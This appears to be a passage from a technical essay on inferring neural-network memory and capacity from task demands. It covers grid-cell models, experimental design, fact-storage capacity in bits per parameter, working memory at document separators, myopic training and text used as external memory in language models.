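| Encode position | Place cells | Cells with several irregular firing places | Place cells |
| Encode position and support path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules | Place cells |

In this comparison, grid modules appear only when the code has to support path integration and neurons are scarce. With enough neurons, the best code consists of place cells whatever the task. Available capacity therefore affects the kind of structure as well as its amount, so predicting grid cells from the task alone would be right only for a small population of neurons.

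These codes are optimal under stated constraints, but ordinary training may not find them. Even so, Dorrell and Whittington consider it well established that networks learn grid cells robustly if they have to encode position, perform path integration and obey biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. It is still unclear exactly which limits are necessary. They count a later network by Schaeffer and colleagues among the successes. It developed several modules without place-cell targets, though its training objective needed several specially chosen terms.

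The mechanism is still unclear. In standard recurrent networks that learn path integration and develop grid cells, units with band-like activity seem to do the integration, and the networks can perform the task without their grid cells. Mice with disrupted grid cells, by contrast, get worse at path integration. The trained networks may therefore resemble the brain in their activity but not in how they use it. The brain also has cells that combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction of movement. Hand-wired models of path integration reproduce these cells, but no model that derives the code from a task and constraints has yet reproduced them together with the other main features of the grid system.

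Researchers have replaced the original claim that path integration by itself gives rise to grid cells with the claim that it does so under particular limits, which fits much more of the data. But they arrived at those limits over a decade in which everyone already knew that the networks were supposed to produce grid cells. Fiete and her colleagues doubt that anyone would have found grid cells in such networks without knowing about them beforehand.

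### Separating the two routes

A crossed design is the most direct remedy when architectures differ in something researchers can vary step by step, such as width. It separates the effect of width from the effect of demand and shows where one changes the effect of the other. Other properties may still vary with width, since wider networks may also train in a lazier regime. Combinations that fail to train leave gaps in the results, and the number of training runs grows quickly. Four widths and four levels of demand, with ten random starts and five learning rates each, require 800 runs.

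Some architectures differ in too many ways to arrange by size, especially when a search or evolution produced them. Researchers can then swap the tasks, training the architecture chosen for task A on task B and vice versa, and compare the results with the original pairings. If each architecture uses about the same capacity on both tasks, the choice of architecture explains the original difference. If used capacity depends on the task instead, training explains it. Each network has to be trained from scratch, because networks can keep structure from an earlier task that a new one doesn't require, as Turner and Barak's networks did. A swap shows how much the whole design contributes but not which of its features is responsible, and it provides little evidence about tasks that neither architecture was chosen for.

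Stating a penalty for using each resource and applying the same penalties to every task, as in the experiment by Butkus and colleagues, prevents a designer from quietly giving the harder task a larger network. The result is the combined effect of demand through both routes under one explicit rule. Finding out how much each route contributes would still require swapping tasks between the finished architectures. Conclusions can also change with the penalties, so it is worth testing several sets of them, along with more than one way of putting errors on different tasks on a common scale.

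Researchers can also choose the architecture using other tasks and then freeze it, so that they can't adapt it, even unintentionally, to the tasks they want to compare. But many standard architectures became standard because they did well on similar problems, and freezing the design doesn't remove that influence. The frozen architecture may also suit some of the tasks badly, so that a failure of training is mistaken for an effect of the task's demands. A reasonable compromise is to fix the architecture in advance but tune the learning rate on each task, with the same number of attempts for each and accuracy as the only criterion. Choosing the learning rate that gives the most grid-like units would again let the researchers' choices shape the result.

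Finally, before training anything, researchers can write down the structure they expect, how they will measure it and the training settings they will use. This addresses the main complaint in the grid-cell dispute, because nobody can then adjust the readout until the expected pattern appears. It works best for structures no one has seen yet, since researchers predicting grid cells can still draw on earlier models. Even a successful prediction doesn't distinguish between the two routes. The researcher at the invented company could have published a prediction of 3.2 directions per item for the next network and been exactly right, even though the number of items had no effect on training.

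## Applying the inference to large language models

A researcher can count the input histories that a flip-flop network must distinguish, but nobody can do this for ordinary text. Almost any two pages of a novel imply different probabilities for what follows, so perfect prediction would need an enormous memory. A more useful quantity is the least memory a model needs to reach some realistic level of error. Calculating it would require a complete description of the process that produces text, like the one Shai and colleagues used to work out the belief states for their artificial sources.

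A language model also uses the same parameters to translate, write code and answer questions about medieval history, so a measurement of its used capacity can't be attributed to any one of these tasks. Developers choose the size of a new model partly by how earlier models performed on similar text, so task demands may have affected the architecture as well as the training.

Researchers can get around the first problem by replacing ordinary text with data whose content they know exactly. This works best for stored knowledge.

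### Counting stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists and turned them into English sentences. The lengths of the lists determine how many bits there are to learn. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, each person's details contain

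$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \ \text{bits}.$$

The network also has to store which names occur. There were 160 million possible names, so for $N$ people this adds about $\log_2(160\ \text{million}/N)$ bits per person, or 7.3 bits when $N$ is one million.

Allen-Zhu and Li used each network's prediction errors to work out how much of this information it had stored. A network that gives the right employer a probability of one has stored all eight bits of that fact, and a network that gives every employer the same probability has stored none. For cases in between, they subtracted the remaining uncertainty from the total. They counted only names and values, so a network got no credit for predicting the stock phrases around them.

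When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This was true of networks with one million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings instead of English text. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. The researchers calculated the encoded length of the whole dataset, subtracted it from the total number of bits, and counted the difference as memorised. As they added strings, the memorised total rose until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged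 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter had 16 bits and 3.83 when it had 32, an increase of only about 9 percent for twice the raw storage.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why this estimate is higher than the one from the biographies. Morris and colleagues counted every token, while the biography estimate left out the English phrases that the networks also had to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored slightly less about people when each biography always had the same wording, and they suggest that those networks wasted capacity on memorising the sentences. The biography networks also had to produce a fact from differently worded biographies, whereas a random string always appears in the same form. Training length matters too. Morris and colleagues showed their models about two billion strings in total, so each string in a set of a million appeared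 about 2,000 times. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

### From a number of facts to a number of parameters

Random facts make it possible to prove a minimum size. Suppose there are $N$ facts, each with $T$ equally likely values. There are then $T^N$ possible datasets, and a network that gets every fact right needs different parameter values for each of them. A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has $2^{bP}$ possible settings, so

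$$P \ge \frac{N \log_2 T}{b}.$$

The inference works only if the facts are random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for a single fixed dataset, there is no minimum amount of information the parameters must store, because someone could build the facts into the architecture instead.

For a million of the invented people, the network has to store about 54.9 million bits (47.6 for each person's details and 7.3 for the name). This leads to three different answers about size:

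- With 16-bit parameters, no network can store everything with fewer than about 3.4 million parameters.
- If 2.3 bits per parameter is the most that training achieves, a trained network needs about 24 million.
- Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks learned nearly everything when the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 31 million should be enough.

Only the first of these is a proof. The other two describe what one kind of training achieved with one kind of data. The sevenfold gap between the first and the second leaves open whether better weights exist that training doesn't find.

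One way to investigate is to write the weights by hand. In 2026, interpretability researchers set this as a public challenge for a very small network that reads two tokens and predicts a third. The pairings were random, so the network could only memorise them. In their own attempt, the researchers assigned a set of units to each possible answer and chose the weights so that all the units for the correct answer stayed at zero. At 90 percent accuracy, the handwritten networks stored roughly 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks, though the number grew almost as fast with network size. When the researchers kept the handwritten input weights and trained only the output weights, the gap narrowed to about 3.5 times.

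Someone who had used the handwritten design to estimate how many parameters a set of facts requires would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of about ten. The trained networks also seemed to store facts in a different way, by which units were active and not by which were silent. (One of the researchers has since mentioned that AI agents found handwritten solutions about as good as the trained ones, but nobody had checked these carefully at that point.)

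Training can also fail to find good weights. One variant of the network never learned more than 504 facts, but it recalled 672 after a participant copied in weights from a network trained without normalisation, a step that rescales the activity. Morris and colleagues likewise treat their figures as lower limits on the architecture's capacity, since gradient descent may not find the best solution.

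### Why a larger model need not store more

The inference from facts to parameters doesn't work in reverse. Suppose a company trains a model with a billion parameters on the same million biographies. At 2 bits per parameter it could store two billion bits, but the biographies contain only about 55 million, so it would use about 0.055 bits per parameter for them. Doubling the model's size would halve that figure. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, every model with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely, so the larger models had nothing further to memorise.

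Even when there is plenty to learn, a model may store much less than its size allows. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that repeated 100 times during training with seven times as much "junk" text, and the capacity available for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced this drop to a factor of two. The facts and the network's size were the same in both cases, so no one could have used them to predict the tenfold difference in what the network stored.

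*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* applies the inference in the direction that works, estimating the number of parameters in closed models from the facts they can recall. A model that correctly recalls a certain number of unpredictable facts needs enough parameters to store them. Turning this minimum into an estimate of actual size requires assuming that models of similar size fill a similar share of their parameters with such facts. The junk-text experiment gives some reason to be careful with this assumption, since developers rarely disclose exactly what was in their training data.

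### Facts in real text

Real facts are hard to count because they are seldom independent. Even in the invented biographies, the city where each person worked was always the location of their employer's headquarters. A network could therefore learn 263 pairs of employers and cities once and apply them to millions of people, so the city adds nothing to the 47.6 bits.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind call this kind of problem "memorisation with rules of thumb". In one of their examples, English plurals, adding an "s" is usually right, so a network only has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Similarly, an athlete's name may give a weak clue to their sport, perhaps through the country the name comes from. Each clue reduces the number of bits a network has to store, but nobody has a list of all the clues in internet text.

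Estimates of the total therefore vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with seven billion parameters could store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a study by Lu and colleagues, who estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections and make different assumptions about training, but their parameter counts differ by a factor of more than 100. That gap is too large to infer a model's contents from a phrase like "general knowledge".

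Large language models can't memorise most of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. So the same parameters can hold mostly specific passages or mostly general patterns, depending on the amount of training text.

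Knowing which facts a model stores also doesn't help much in working out how it stores them. The DeepMind researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, a language model that could recall the sports of 1,500 athletes. Even with ten equally common sports, that is only about 5,000 bits. They traced the recall to five layers with about 50,000 units in total but couldn't fully explain how those layers did it. They argue that this is to be expected, because if facts follow no pattern, a network has no meaningful intermediate steps to represent, and the only complete description of what it does may be a list of the facts. The minimum number of bits is still well defined, but it doesn't help an interpretability researcher decide what to look for.

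### Working memory at the end of a document

The amount of working memory that text requires changes from one token to the next. A model may need to keep track of a dozen characters near the end of a short story, but if an unrelated recipe follows, it can drop them all. Many training datasets put a separator token between documents like these. Researchers can therefore observe the same network at high and low demand without changing its weights.

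Parnichkun and colleagues measured effective state-size (ESS) token by token in several open-weight language models. In Falcon Mamba 7B, for example, ESS dropped noticeably at each separator, though the drop's visibility depended on the tolerance, the threshold below which ESS ignores a singular value. To compare layer types, they then trained four models with a billion parameters each under identical conditions.

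| Layer type | What can weaken old information | Drop at separators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Weights calculated from the text | Visible from a tolerance of 0.01 |
| Gated linear attention | Fading that depends on the current token | Visible from 0.1 |
| Weighted linear attention | Fading at a fixed rate | Slight, and only at 1.0 |
| Linear attention | Nothing | None |

The ranking makes sense because only the first two types in the table can respond to the separator. Weighted linear attention weakens old information at the same rate whether the next token is a separator or a comma.

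Parnichkun and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, given the model's predictions. All four models except linear attention had similar perplexity. They differed much more when perplexity was computed only on tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. On that measure, the models ranked in nearly the same order as in the table.

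An average over all tokens can easily hide a difference in recall between two models. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one token in 20 depends on recall, and that one model's perplexity on those tokens is 2.7 times the other's. If the two models are equally good on all other tokens, their overall perplexity differs by only about 5 percent. Since models with very different recall abilities can reach the same score, "predicts text with a perplexity of 15" is a poor description of a task for inferring memory.

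High ESS alone would also have been misleading. In the associative recall experiments, linear attention used more of its state than the two types with fading, but on real text its inability to clear that state seems to be a handicap. Parnichkun and colleagues conclude that recall in language depends on adjusting how much memory is in use as well as on having enough of it. Their evidence is a ranking of four models that also differ in other ways, so the adjustment may accompany good recall without causing it. A more direct test would be to prevent one trained model's state from clearing at separators and check whether recall gets worse.

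### Preparing for later tokens

Earlier studies found that a transformer's internal values at one token partly predict tokens beyond the next one. This could be because the model has learned to plan ahead, or because information that helps predict the next token is also useful later. After the words "The capital of France", for example, a model needs to represent France to predict "is" and the words after it. It can reuse that representation at later tokens even if training never encouraged it to prepare for them.

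Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested this by removing the training incentive to prepare. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the error there and at every later position that reads its results. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the total adjustment follows

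$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j,$$

where $\nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$ describes how the error at $j$ changes with the computation at $i$. The terms with $j > i$ reward a model for computing something now that will help later. Wu and colleagues deleted those terms and kept only the ones with $j = i$. They call this myopic training. A myopic model can still read everything that earlier positions computed, and it learns how to read it, but mistakes at later positions no longer affect what the earlier ones compute.

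They first tried this on an artificial task that is very hard without preparation. At each step, a small transformer received a random number $x_n$. Most of the time it only had to repeat that number, but with probability $p$ it had to output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

which depends on the ten previous numbers. The easy method is to calculate $\sin(10\,x_n)$ as soon as each number arrives, although this is no use for the current output, and to add up the stored results when necessary. A model that hasn't prepared has to calculate ten sines at once in a single layer.

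The ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.1, and the myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Probes on the ordinary models found the sine of the current number after the first layer, as the easy method requires. A probe that takes weighted sums couldn't have calculated the sine itself from $x_n$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. The ordinary models calculated sines in advance even when $p$ was 0.01, where there is a 90 percent chance that no later output will need a given sine. Someone who observed such a model briefly might well conclude that most of these calculations served no purpose.

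The results for language were quite different. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which gives the model no incentive to prepare for later tokens. A model that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33. Access to earlier text reduced the ordinary model's error by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94 percent of this benefit. Most of the information that was useful for later tokens was evidently there because it also helped to predict the next token.

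Preparing for later tokens also made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. To measure this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that only had to predict the next token, because it took its information about earlier text from an ordinary model that was already trained. This model's error was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that preparation mattered more in the larger ones. The text was the same for every size, so preparation increased with available capacity while the task stayed fixed. However, they started with models that had already gone through ordinary training and continued training them with one method or the other, so part of the gap may reflect how well models of different sizes adapt to a change of method. Even the largest of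 these models is small by today's standards. The trend is a reason to expect more preparation in larger models, but it doesn't show how much more. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for planning far ahead.

### Text as external memory

A language model can hold less information internally if it writes out intermediate results before it answers. Suppose it has to multiply 4,327 by 58. If it writes down that 50 times 4,327 is 216,350 and that 8 times 4,327 is 34,616, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. If it has to answer at once, it must hold something equivalent to those results in its internal values.

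A transformer's cache grows with the text, so the model enlarges its working memory by writing. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state gets this benefit only if it can reread its text.

The cache contains far more numbers than the text contains tokens, but no more information about the past, because anyone with the text and the parameters can recompute the whole cache. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 15,600 bits, so the cache can't hold more than that about them. The cache does store results, such as the sines in the artificial task, that the model would otherwise have to calculate later.

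Text is external memory in the fullest sense when a program saves a model's notes, clears everything else, and gives the notes back later. Suppose a task requires keeping $k$ histories apart across such a break. If the notes have $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and $M$ is the number of bits that survive the break in any other form, then

$$M + L \log_2 V \ge \log_2 k.$$

The 128 values in the longest associative recall lists contain up to 1,664 bits. A note of 128 tokens from the same vocabulary can hold all of them, so $M$ can be zero. If a model works through a long project with a file of notes, the counting bound applies to the model and the file together, so it sets no minimum for the model's own state across the break.

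A model's failure to solve a problem without writing out its work isn't good evidence about its memory. As Wu and colleagues note, a transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token it produces. Writing out a solution gives it more tokens, and therefore more processing, so a model that multiplies correctly only when it writes out its work may otherwise have run out of processing steps rather than memory.

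Replacing written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can help separate the benefit of extra processing from that of written intermediate results. Filler tokens give a model the same number of extra steps but no intermediate results to read back as text. If the model does as well with dots as with written steps, the extra processing was enough, and the intermediate results must have been in its internal values. Wu and colleagues found evidence in a multiplication task that models can use filler tokens only because ordinary training rewards preparation. Their myopic models may be unable to benefit from them.

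Researchers can also test whether a model relies on what it wrote by changing the text. If they replace 216,350 with 216,450 and the final answer rises by 100, the model was using the written number. If the answer stays correct, the model may have held the right number internally or recalculated it from the question. Researchers can rule out recalculation by removing the question before the model continues, along with the cache entries for the question and for any later tokens that drew on it.
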